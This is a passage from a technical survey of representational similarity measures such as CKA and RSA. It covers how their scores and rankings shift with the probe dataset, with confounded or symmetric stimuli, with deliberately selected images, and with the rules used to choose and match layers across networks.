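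Their explanation is that ImageNet pictures offer many ways to identify an object, including its background, so networks can succeed with different features. Fewer features are useful for distinguishing one flower species from another. This is plausible, but the categories are rough and their correlations overlap. CIFAR-10, for example, counts as multi-domain, although its low-resolution images show only vehicles and animals. Some networks may also have learned features specific to ImageNet during training, which would weaken the correlation there. Under either explanation, a test of whether accurate networks converge can give different results on flowers and on ImageNet.

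### How far the ranking can be trusted

*Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) used CKA and Procrustes distance to compare networks on data unlike the training data and on narrow parts of the training data, such as a single class. The similarity of two networks changed in both cases, but relative comparisons, such as whether network A or network C is closer to network B, changed little "for reasonable datasets". Brown and colleagues regard this as a reason to trust similarity measures on real-world models.

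The two studies agree that scores change with the data and that the ranking changes less. They disagree about how much less, and much of that disagreement may come from their choice of networks and datasets. Ciernik and colleagues note that earlier work, including *Wild Comparisons*, covered only a few models. A small set of networks with clearly different similarities would produce few reversals even if the scores changed considerably. The lowest correlations in Ciernik and colleagues' study came from aircraft and medical images, which might not count as reasonable datasets for comparing general-purpose networks. "Reasonable" needs to be defined independently of the results, because otherwise any dataset that reversed the ranking could be excluded.

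With a correlation of 0.756, the order of two pairs of networks, ranked by similarity score, can often change from one dataset to another. If the scores on two datasets follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the probability that two randomly chosen pairs change order is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. This is about 23% for a correlation of 0.756, about 28% for one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% for one standard deviation above. Even with a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 10%.

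Reversals are more common among pairs with similar scores. The following probabilities assume a correlation of 0.756 and scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 on both datasets.

| Difference between two pairs on the first dataset | Probability of the opposite order on the second |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42% |
| 0.10 | 34% |
| 0.20 | 21% |
| 0.40 | 5% |

Real scores are not exactly normal, and pairs that share a network are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide. Going by them, a difference of 0.05 on one dataset is almost useless for predicting the order on another, while a difference of 0.40 usually predicts it correctly. The optimistic and pessimistic descriptions can therefore both be correct, depending on how far apart the pairs' scores are.

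Scores averaged over groups of networks can be much more stable than scores for individual pairs. *Barycentric alignment*, a method that maps many networks into a common space, gives each image a score for how similarly a group of networks represents it. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) fitted the maps on ImageNet and then compared these scores between groups of networks. The pattern of agreement between groups was nearly the same for ImageNet and THINGS images, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the scores also depended on the data used to fit the maps. For pictures of animals, maps fitted only on animals gave scores almost unrelated to those from maps fitted without animals.

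### Language models on different texts

Researchers have tested fewer kinds of text in this way. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computed CKA for 23 language models and averaged the scores over all pairs of layers. They used four probe datasets: WikiText (encyclopedia text), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics problems), and TruthfulQA (questions that test whether models give truthful answers). The scores from GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively weakly with each other.

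Potter and colleagues then had the models play cooperative games in pairs, including each model with a copy of itself, and tested whether more similar models cooperated better. More similar models did cooperate better, whichever dataset was used to compute the scores. In a word-guessing game, an increase in CKA from 0 to 1 predicted 88% more correct guesses with WikiText and 58% to 63% more with the other datasets. In a game about dividing a dollar, the same increase predicted 30% more money with WikiText and 14% to 16% more with the others. Potter and colleagues found no difference in effect size between datasets, although WikiText gave the largest estimates in both of these games.

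They contrast this with the finding that the link between similarity and accuracy depends on the dataset. But Ciernik and colleagues changed the images used to measure similarity and the classification task at the same time, so either change could produce a different result. In the language-model study, the games stayed the same and only the probe texts changed. Its result shows that scores from several texts can predict the same behavior even when the scores do not fully agree.

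Narrower sets of text can lower similarity, depending on what the sentences have in common. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using RSA with correlation distance. They built several kinds of sentence groups, each with 150 starting sentences and 50 related sentences for each one. The average RSA score was 0.48 across the varied starting sentences, and they then computed the score within the groups of related sentences.

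| What the sentences in a group share | Mean RSA |
|---|---|
| Task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| Relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

Similarity between models fell substantially when all the sentences shared a grammatical form, but not when they shared only a topic or meaning. This may be because the models represent differences in form in much the same way, but differences in content less similarly. Paraphrases still differ in form, so their similarity scores can remain high. When every sentence has the same form, the score depends more on differences in content.

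Wu and Khosla also found higher similarity on two collections of web text than on a set of control sentences, and the two web collections gave similar results. This resembles the pattern for images, where datasets of the same kind agreed best. Wu and Khosla warn that absolute RSA scores may not be comparable between their experiments, because both the sentences and the models can differ.

Scores are also hard to compare across languages because the texts in some languages may be more alike than those in others. In the experiment with multilingual text models by Cui and colleagues, languages closer to English tended to get higher CKA scores only after the researchers had removed the effect of input similarity. Scores may also change with sample size or the spread of the activations, and a separate baseline for each dataset can help detect this. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*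 (2026) compares models trained on nine single languages, using translated sentences from four collections. For each pair of languages, the researchers computed CKA once with each sentence matched to its translation and once with the sentences of one language shuffled. If both scores rise from one collection to another, at least part of the increase may come from sample size or activation spread. If only the matched score rises, the models represent the sentences in the second collection more similarly.

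## Probe sets with correlated, symmetric or hand-picked inputs

Shuffling the pairing of inputs shows whether a similarity score depends on both networks receiving the same inputs, but not which property of the inputs makes the networks similar. If every round object in the probe dataset is smooth and every angular one is rough, a network that responds only to shape and a network that responds only to texture will arrange the objects identically.

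### Two features that occur together

Suppose networks S and T each have a single unit. The unit in S has activation 1 for round objects and −1 for angular ones, and the unit in T has activation 1 for smooth objects and −1 for rough ones. The table gives both units' activations for two probe datasets of four objects each.

| Correlated set | S | T | Crossed set | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
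| round, smooth | 1 | 1 | round, smooth | 1 | 1 |
| round, smooth | 1 | 1 | round, rough | 1 | −1 |
| angular, rough | −1 | −1 | angular, smooth | −1 | 1 |
| angular, rough | −1 | −1 | angular, rough | −1 | −1 |

On the correlated set, the two representation matrices are the same, so every measure gives a perfect match, including a linear CKA of 1. On the crossed set, CKA is 0. RSA with Euclidean distances is −0.5 because no two objects in this small set share both shape and texture. With many objects of each type, RSA would approach 0.

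Natural data usually lie between these extremes. For layers with one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. If round and angular objects are equally common, smooth and rough objects are too, and a share $p$ of the objects has the usual pairing of shape and texture, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(S,T)=(2p-1)^2$$

CKA is still 0.64 when exceptions make up 10% of the objects, and 0.25 when they make up 25%. Neither collecting more objects of the same kind nor debiasing would lower these scores, because S and T do arrange such objects in similar ways.

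The two features don't even have to take matching values, because RSA and CKA compare relations between inputs. It is enough that inputs far apart in one feature are also far apart in the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

### Networks that classify by a single pixel

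Dujmović and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with 100 points in a plane, arranged in two clusters. One artificial system computed the similarity of two points from the distance between them, and the other from the angle between them as seen from the origin. The correlation between the two tables of similarities was high when the clusters were centered on (1, 8) and (8, 1), and low when they were centered on (1, 1) and (8, 8). The centers are 9.9 apart in both cases, but the angle between them is 76° in the first and 0° in the second.

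They then built the same kind of confound into photographs.

1. Train VGG-16, an image network, on CIFAR-10, and compute the median distance between each pair of the ten categories in its last convolutional layer.
2. Choose ten pixel positions, one for each category, so that the distances between positions have a rank correlation above 0.90 with the distances between categories.
3. Mark the position for its category in every picture, and train a second network on the altered pictures.
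4. Train other networks in the same way, but with pixel positions whose distances are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances.

The networks trained on altered pictures classified perfectly when the pixel was present and were close to chance without it. The normal network performed equally well either way, so it relied on different features. Yet on altered pictures, the RSA score between the normal network and the network with matched pixel positions was about as high as the score between two normal networks. Scores were much lower for networks with other pixel positions, and on unaltered pictures they were low for all the pixel networks.

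The choice of test pictures probably helped raise these similarity scores. Dujmović and colleagues computed them on 50 pictures, the five from each category whose activations best matched the category's average. This selection removes much of the variation within categories and leaves mainly the distances between categories, which the pixel positions imitated.

A third study replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. The monkeys had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories. Networks that relied on a 5-by-5-pixel patch matched the brain data as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the original pictures, as long as the patch positions followed the brain's category distances. The main comparison used only the 28 distances between categories, but the results were similar with the full table for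 all pictures.

In these experiments, Dujmović and colleagues had copied the confound from the target geometry, and natural features would rarely match a target so closely by accident. Their last study therefore placed the pixels without using the brain data. The pictures showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. They placed pixels for animate things close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Across five such arrangements, the pixel networks matched human brain responses to 92 pictures as well as normally trained networks did. With random positions, the match was significantly weaker.

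Ordinary features could follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than airplanes in shape, and probably in color and texture too, so networks that use different features could still agree on which categories are close. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that wrong inferences from high RSA scores are probable. Their experiments are better evidence that such errors are possible than that they are probable, because every confound was an artificial mark that predicted the category perfectly. They acknowledge that they did not establish whether such confounds caused the similarity in earlier studies. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, they argue that existing datasets probably contain such confounds.

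They recommend testing more varied datasets, manipulating the suspected features in controlled experiments, and combining several similarity measures. Combining measures helps least when the confound is complete, because S and T produce identical activations on the correlated set and no measure computed from those activations can distinguish them. Regressing out the similarity of the raw inputs, as Cui and colleagues did, would also fail with the single pixel, which barely changes the distance between two pictures. Crossing the features works, but a researcher has to know or guess which features to cross.

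Whether a high score between S and T is an error depends on what "representation" means. Dujmović and colleagues want to know which properties of the world a system extracts, and the score is misleading for that purpose. A researcher who thinks a representation consists only of the relations between internal states could accept that S and T represent the correlated objects alike, but would still have to specify the inputs, because the two networks have nothing in common on the crossed set.

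### When one feature hides another

Similarity scores can also be low for networks that compute the same features but represent them with different amounts of variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even.

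The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. The first two principal components separated the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature and barely reflected the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, optimizer and task reversed them.

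These differences in variance also affect RSA and CKA. Suppose that networks P and Q each have one unit for the easy feature and one for the hard feature. In P the variances are 9 and 1, perhaps because it learned the easy feature first, while in Q they are equal. A third network computes only the easy feature. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(P,Q)=\frac{9+1}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\approx0.78,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(P,\text{easy only})=\frac{9}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}}\approx0.99$$

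P scores higher with a network that cannot do the hard task than with Q, which does both tasks. A probe dataset in which every input has the same value for the easy feature would correct the ranking. Only the hard feature then varies, and the CKA between P and Q is 1. The easy-only network gives the same activation for every input, so its similarity to P is undefined.

*Contravariance Theory* splits each network's table of similarities into a core that the task requires and a remainder that the task does not constrain. The remainder, which includes the effect of duplicated units, can dominate raw RSA. The theory includes procedures for removing the remainder, but it guarantees matching cores only for networks that have no redundant parts and solve sufficiently hard tasks. Braun and colleagues found that networks may not be comparable even under constraints that allow only one table of similarities.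 Two such constraints produced different tables for the same function, so RSA between the resulting networks was imperfect.

### Symmetric stimuli

Two networks with exactly the same kind of units can also get different scores because their units cover the stimuli from different starting points. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) studied this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, using stimuli with a symmetry, meaning a change such as rotation that leaves their overall distribution the same.

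In their main example, the stimuli are directions on a circle and the network has four ReLU units. Each unit responds most strongly to one preferred direction and not at all to directions 90° or more away. The preferred directions are 90° apart, starting at any angle $\varphi$. A linear readout can recover the stimulus direction exactly for any $\varphi$, because subtracting the activation of one unit from that of the opposite unit gives the stimulus's position along that axis.

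It does affect the Gram matrix. For four test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and $\varphi$ between 0° and 90°, the uncentered matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho&0&\rho\\\rho&1&\rho&0\\0&\rho&1&\rho\\\rho&0&\rho&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

At $\varphi=0°$, each stimulus activates a different unit, so the activation vectors of any two stimuli have an inner product of 0. At $\varphi=45°$, each stimulus activates two units and shares one with each neighbor, so the inner product for neighboring stimuli is 0.5. Rotating the preferred directions therefore changes the angles between activation vectors. This affects CKA and RSA, whereas rotating the activation space does not, because it preserves those angles.

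The size of the effect depends on which directions the researcher tests. After centering, the CKA between the networks with $\varphi=0°$ and $\varphi=45°$ is 0.82 on these four stimuli, but about 0.94 on stimuli spread evenly around the circle. Rotating the four stimuli by 22.5° places them equally far from the nearest preferred directions in both networks, so the two Gram matrices become identical and CKA is 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth likewise warn that a finite set of test stimuli can mask or exaggerate the difference.

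Changing the starting angle, or making the equivalent change for another symmetry, provably never affects performance on a task that respects the symmetry, as long as the readout changes to match. This result does not cover tasks that treat some directions as special, such as detecting whether a line is exactly vertical. The effect also appears in networks trained on images. During continued training, or with a penalty on activity, a network's code can drift from one starting point to another, which changes the network's similarity to its earlier self but not its function.

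The effect is probably largest when only a few units respond to each stimulus. With eight evenly spaced ReLU units instead of four, CKA between two networks offset by half the spacing would be above 0.99 over the whole circle.

### Choosing images that make networks disagree

Researchers have also chosen probe inputs deliberately to raise or lower agreement between networks. Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment, held a competition with two tracks. In the first, entrants looked for the 1,000 images, from ImageNet's validation set or the ObjectNet collection, on which a fixed set of image networks would disagree most. In the second, they looked for the 20 networks that agreed most on a fixed set of images. Re-Align reported seven submissions, with 90 attempts in the first track and 81 in the second.

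The winning entry in the first track, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives. It starts from the observation that images from several categories produce a strong pattern in the Gram matrix. If $M$ contains each image's category average and $W$ its deviation from that average, then $X=M+W$, and with centering matrix $H$ the centered Gram matrix is

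$$H\left(MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top\right)H$$

Networks that classify well tend to agree on the first term, which separates dogs from cars and furniture. If all the images belong to one category, the rows of $M$ are identical, so centering turns them into zeros and leaves only the deviations within the category.

Shared category patterns could raise CKA considerably. Suppose two networks have identical category patterns, which make up 60% of the squared size of each Gram matrix, and the remaining parts have a cosine of 0.3. If we ignore the mixed terms, CKA is $0.6+0.4\times0.3=0.72$. Without the category patterns, it is 0.3.

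The team began with 6,250 images from 125 ImageNet classes and recorded the activations of 25 networks. A search procedure then repeatedly swapped images in and out to reduce the average CKA between those networks. The final 1,000 images gave an average CKA of 0.446 across the competition's roughly 141 networks. The team suggests that within one category, convolutional networks group images by texture and background, while vision transformers group them by pose and outline. They did not test this.

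*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), by the same team, says that restricting the images to dog breeds removes the category signal entirely. That is too strong. The restriction removes broad differences, such as the one between dogs and cars, but the 125 kinds of animal are still separate classes in ImageNet, and networks trained on ImageNet have learned to tell them apart.

The score also reflects both the restriction to dog pictures and the search. Separating their effects would require the average CKA for 1,000 random dog pictures and for 1,000 mixed pictures chosen by the same search. The restriction alone may not be enough to lower the score, since Ciernik and colleagues found high similarity between supervised networks on pictures of cat and dog breeds, although the difference between cats and dogs could have raised those scores.

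Another entry, *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* (2026), searched all of ImageNet's validation set for images that networks represented differently. It compared each image's coordinates along one network's principal components with its coordinates along another's. The signs and order of these components need not match between networks, and the entry describes no step to align them. The image rankings from 16, 32 and 64 components were nearly uncorrelated, with rank correlations of at most about 0.15. The entry interprets this as a sign that the rankings carry complementary information, but it could equally mean that they were mostly arbitrary.

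The team that won the first track also won the second, with *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*. Its 20 networks had an average CKA of 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the baseline submission. The team had expected vision transformers to do best, but the search chose mostly small convolutional networks. The team argues that networks with little capacity cannot develop individual solutions and therefore converge. The selection only partly supports this, since it includes VGG-11, which has more than 130 million weights.

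### Diagnosing differences and estimating similarity

Networks represent the difference between dogs and cars, and agreement about it is not spurious. The dog-breed entry recommends measuring "genuine" alignment with images from a single category, which excludes this difference. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether networks agree on finer details.

A low score on selected images can show that networks differ somewhere, but it does not estimate how similar they are on typical images. The search minimizes the score, so the result partly depends on the networks used in the search. In the team's first version, the 11 networks used in the search had an average CKA of 0.416 on the chosen images, while the competition's networks averaged 0.453. With 25 networks in the search, the averages were 0.441 and 0.446. The team attributes the improvement to a more representative set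 of networks, including some that take images at other resolutions.

Estimating typical similarity requires a random sample from a defined population of inputs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes methods that treat the stimuli as such a sample, so that conclusions extend to untested stimuli. These methods cannot generalize a result from images found by searching for low similarity scores.

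Selected inputs are more informative when the researcher tests them on something that played no part in the selection. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) selected, from a fixed set of stimuli, those on which artificial networks agreed most and those on which they agreed least. The networks also differed more from human brain responses on the stimuli where they disagreed with each other. The stimuli were not selected for this mismatch with the brain, so it was a separate finding. It describes the two extremes of the set, not the average stimulus.

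Dujmović and colleagues similarly recommend selecting stimuli for which competing models make different predictions. For S and T, these are the round, rough objects and the angular, smooth ones. If such objects make up 10% of a natural population, the CKA of 0.64 correctly measures how similarly S and T arrange typical objects, while the CKA of 0 on the crossed set shows that they respond to different features.

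## How the choice of layers changes the result

Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 similarity scores on the same probe dataset, because a researcher can compare any layer of one with any layer of the other. These scores form a matrix $S$, where $S_{\ell m}$ is the score between layer $\ell$ of the first network and layer $m$ of the second. Most studies report a single number for each pair of networks, so they need a rule for choosing or combining entries, and the choice of rule can change which networks look most alike.

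### Reducing the matrix to one number

The simplest rule for choosing layers compares only the last hidden layers. Another compares layers at equal relative depth, such as the layers halfway through each network, and averages the scores. A third finds the best match for each layer of the first network and averages those scores. Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers. One-to-one matching uses each layer at most once and selects the pairing with the highest total score.

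Suppose that networks A, B and C have three layers each, and that comparing A with B and A with C gives these matrices, with one row for each layer of A:

$$S_{AB}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.5&0.3\\0.5&0.7&0.5\\0.3&0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad S_{AC}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8&0.3\\0.4&0.9&0.4\\0.3&0.8&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

| Rule | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Equal relative depth | 0.67 | 0.53 |
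| Best match for each layer of A | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Best match for each layer of B or C | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Maximum over all pairs | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| One-to-one matching | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Average over all pairs | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A is closer to C by two of the rules, closer to B by four, and equally close to both by the plain average. The rules disagree because C's middle layer resembles every layer of A, while C's other two layers don't closely resemble any of A's. The maximum uses only this middle layer. The best-match rule counts it three times when matching each layer of A to a layer of C, but only once when matching each layer of C to a layer of A, so the ranking also depends on the direction of the comparison.

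A high maximum score across layer pairs is good evidence that some layer of A resembles some layer of C, but poor evidence that the two networks process their inputs through similar stages. Comparing layers at equal relative depth or matching them one-to-one is more relevant for showing similar stages.

The term "last layer" can be ambiguous. In their study of 16 language models, Wu and Khosla read activations at two points near the end of each network that differ only by a normalization step, and they warn that the two points may give different similarity scores. They also found that, at the first layer, sentences with their words in scrambled order gave nearly as much similarity between models as intact sentences did, but the score for scrambled sentences fell in deeper layers. A researcher who used only the first layer might conclude that word order hardly affects the similarity of language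 models.

### Finding the corresponding layer

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of whether a similarity measure can match layers correctly. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was in the same position. Random guessing would succeed about one time in ten.

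| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

These results helped establish CKA as a standard measure. Much of its advantage came from the denominator, since the numerator alone identified only 22.2% of the layers. Without normalization, a layer with large activations can get the highest score with almost every other layer. A version of CKA that emphasizes nearby inputs matched linear CKA when set to cover a broader range of inputs, but its accuracy dropped to 80.6% at the narrowest setting.

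A result of 1.4% is well below chance, so mean CCA must have consistently given the wrong layers higher scores. The likely cause is the early convolutional layers, which can be wide enough to get a perfect CCA score with any other layer. In a second test, Kornblith and colleagues compared the encoders of transformers trained from different seeds, whose layers all have the same width. All the measures, including CCA, identified the corresponding layers more often than chance.

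The test assumes that layers in the same position are the most similar, which is reasonable for copies of one network. But two wide untrained networks of the same design could also pass it. The test also checks only which score is highest, so a measure could identify every layer correctly while giving the right layer 0.92 and the wrong ones 0.90.

### Similarity and distance within a network

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, included a test that uses the layers of a single network. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart. For any four layers in the order $i\leq j<k\leq l$, a measure $s$ passes if

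$$s(X_i,X_l)\leq s(X_j,X_k)$$

In other words, the outer two layers should be no more similar to each other than the two layers between them are. Klabunde and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between the similarity of two layers and their closeness, where 1 means that similarity always falls as the layers get further apart. The table gives the average correlation for one network from each domain: GraphSAGE on classifying the nodes of a graph, BERT on sentences from film reviews, and ResNet18 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

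| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes distance (normalized) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbors | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Jaccard similarity is closely related to mutual nearest neighbors. It divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of inputs that are neighbors in either representation.

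PWCCA ordered the layers of GraphSAGE and BERT perfectly but largely failed on ResNet18. Its success with BERT's layers does not show that it is reliable for language models, because it was too sensitive to the random seed when Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT. One would expect both results from a measure that responds strongly to information passed directly from layer to layer, since such a measure can order the layers within a network well and still be poor at comparing networks.

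The low vision scores may also be partly due to ResNet18 itself. Seven of the 24 measures have a correlation of exactly 0.55, including Procrustes distance, linear regression and three measures based on nearest neighbors. These seven probably ranked the pairs of layers in the same order. Measures that work so differently are unlikely to make the same mistakes, so some distant layers of ResNet18 may really be more similar than some close ones. Klabunde and colleagues recognize that skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers, could violate the assumption behind the test, and say they controlled for them.

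### Copied activations

Skip connections are standard in ResNets and transformers. Each block of layers computes an update, adds it to the block's input, and outputs the sum. The output therefore contains a copy of the input, which raises the similarity between the two even if the update is unrelated to the input.

Suppose that the activations entering the first block are isotropic with variance 1, and that each block adds an isotropic update with variance $v$ that is uncorrelated with everything before it. With unlimited inputs, the CKA between the activations after $a$ blocks and after $b$ blocks, where $a<b$, is

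$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1+av}{1+bv}$$

If each update is a third as long as the original activations, then $v=1/9$. The input and output of the first block have a CKA of 0.90, even though the CKA between the update and the input is 0. After nine blocks, the CKA with the original input is still 0.50. Adjacent layers become more similar with depth because each update is smaller relative to the running total, and the CKA between the outputs of the ninth and tenth blocks is about 0.95.

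Kornblith and colleagues saw the effect of this copying in a 62-layer ResNet. Its CKA map had a grid pattern because activations just after an addition were similar to one another, while activations inside the blocks were not. A researcher who recorded only the activations after additions would therefore see much less change from layer to layer than one who recorded only those inside the blocks.

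Neighboring layers can also be similar without skip connections, for example if a layer only rotates its input or if the same few extreme inputs dominate many layers in a row.

High similarity between layers can be a sign that some of them do nothing useful. Kornblith and colleagues built convolutional networks without skip connections in which they repeated each layer two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To check whether those layers still improved the representation, they trained a linear classifier on each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network. This check matters because CKA alone cannot distinguish an idle layer from one that makes a small but useful update.

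Copying also affects comparisons between networks. If layer 10 of one network resembles layer 10 of another, the neighboring layers of the two networks will usually resemble each other too. A wide band of high scores in the matrix may reflect one shared representation that both networks carry forward, and should not be treated as many independent matches.

### Searching for the highest score

Taking the maximum over all pairs of layers introduces a bias of its own. Even if the two networks are unrelated, their scores vary by chance, and the maximum selects the luckiest one. Suppose that each of $M$ scores follows a normal distribution with null mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the null spread. For any positive number $\lambda$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the largest deviation from $\mu$ is at most the sum of the exponentials for all the scores. Taking expected values, and using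 the fact that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, gives

$$e^{\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[\max S]-\mu\right)}\leq\sum_{\ell,m}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(S_{\ell m}-\mu)}\right]=M\,e^{\lambda^2s^2/2}$$

After taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$, the tightest bound comes from $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln M}/s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max S]\leq\mu+s\sqrt{2\ln M}$$

Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, so the bound is $3.15\,s$ above the null mean. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs, which raises the bound to $3.72\,s$. The bound holds whether or not the scores are independent. If they are independent, the expected maximum is about $2.6\,s$ above the mean for the 12-layer networks and $3.2\,s$ for the 32-layer networks. Correlations between neighboring layers usually lower the expected maximum further, because they reduce the effective number of comparisons.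 Gröger and colleagues prove a looser version of the bound for all scores whose upper tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The bias appeared in a test on pairs of artificial models that had between 2 and 128 layers each. The layers consisted of independent random numbers, so no two were related, and each had eight times as many units as there were inputs. The maximum linear CKA was still systematically higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Correcting each score separately before taking the maximum did not remove the increase, but shuffling the inputs and recomputing the maximum each time did.

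The effect of depth is nevertheless tiny beside that of width. For independent isotropic layers of equal width, the null mean $\mu$ is about $d/(n+d)$, and a rough calculation of the variation in the numerator and denominator of CKA gives

$$s\approx\frac{\sqrt{2+2\mu^2}}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units, the null spread is about 0.0008, and going from 12 to 32 layers in both networks raises the bound by about 0.0004. Doubling the layer width raises the null mean from 0.50 to 0.67, an increase several hundred times as large. In the test with artificial models, assuming 1,024 inputs, going from 2 to 128 layers would raise the bound by about 0.0006. The null mean in that test is already 0.89 because of the width.

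Searching for the most similar pair of layers raises the score more when the probe dataset is small. With 50 inputs and a participation ratio of 10 in place of $d$, the null spread $s$ is about 0.024, so a search over 1,024 pairs could add up to 0.09 to a null mean of 0.17. The increase is also larger relative to the baseline for measures with a low baseline. For mutual nearest neighbors with $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, if the neighbor lists of different inputs vary independently, the null mean is about 0.010 and the null spread about 0.001. The same search could raise the expected score to about 0.013, a third above the baseline. Searching also affects debiased CKA, because the expected maximum over many pairs can be above zero even when the score for each pair averages zero.

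The bound assumes that all pairs of layers have the same null mean, but real layers differ in width and participation ratio. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers with a participation ratio of 20 have an ordinary CKA of about 0.02, while two with a participation ratio of 400 have about 0.29. If both networks contain both kinds of layer, the maximum will nearly always come from a pair with the higher ratio. Searching can therefore raise the score far more than would be expected from the null spread, because it selects the layers with the highest baseline. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so when a study compares models of different sizes, an effect of width may look like an effect of depth.

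### Matching networks of different depth

Matching layers by relative depth is a natural rule for networks with different numbers of layers if a deeper network spreads the same processing over more layers. There is some evidence that it does. Kornblith and colleagues found that when they made their networks deeper, the new layers were effectively inserted between the old ones. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of several depths on the same data and compared them with a theoretical network that performs a known sequence of inference steps. As long as the transformers had enough layers to perform the computation, the pattern of similarity across layers stayed qualitatively the same across these depths, as though they had stretched the computation over all the available layers.

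Matching layers by relative depth fails for convolutional networks with repeated layers. If more than half of a network's layers only repeat the last one's representation, its midpoint corresponds to the end of a shallower network. Matching the two networks' midpoints would then compare a finished representation with a half-finished one and give too low a score.

Similar layers in different trained language models seem to be only roughly at the same relative depth. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the nearest neighbors of texts in different models. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B gave similar neighbors to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and layer 30 gave similar neighbors to layer 40. In one example, two corresponding layers shared 6 of a text's 10 nearest neighbors, far more than expected by chance in a large collection of texts. Llama-3.1-8B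 has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layers 30 and 40 are at almost equal relative depth (94% and 95%), but layers 10 and 20 are at 31% and 48%. The Gemma layer closest in relative depth to Llama's layer 10 is layer 13, although these examples don't establish that layer 20 was the best match.

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, proposed a rule that does not fix the correspondence in advance. Optimal transport is a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here, the places are the layers of two networks with $L$ and $M$ layers. Every layer of the first network sends out an equal share of weight, and every layer of the second must receive an equal share:

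$$\min_{P\geq0}\ \sum_{\ell,m}C_{\ell m}P_{\ell m},\qquad \sum_mP_{\ell m}=\frac1L,\qquad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m}=\frac1M$$

The cost $C_{\ell m}$ is the dissimilarity of two layers, and $P_{\ell m}$ is the weight that connects them. If the layers of a two-layer and a three-layer network correspond in order, the first layer of the shallower network would be connected to the first layer of the deeper one with weight $1/3$ and to the second with weight $1/6$. Its second layer would be connected to the second with weight $1/6$ and to the third with weight $1/3$. If the two networks have the same number of layers, some one-to-one matching is always optimal.

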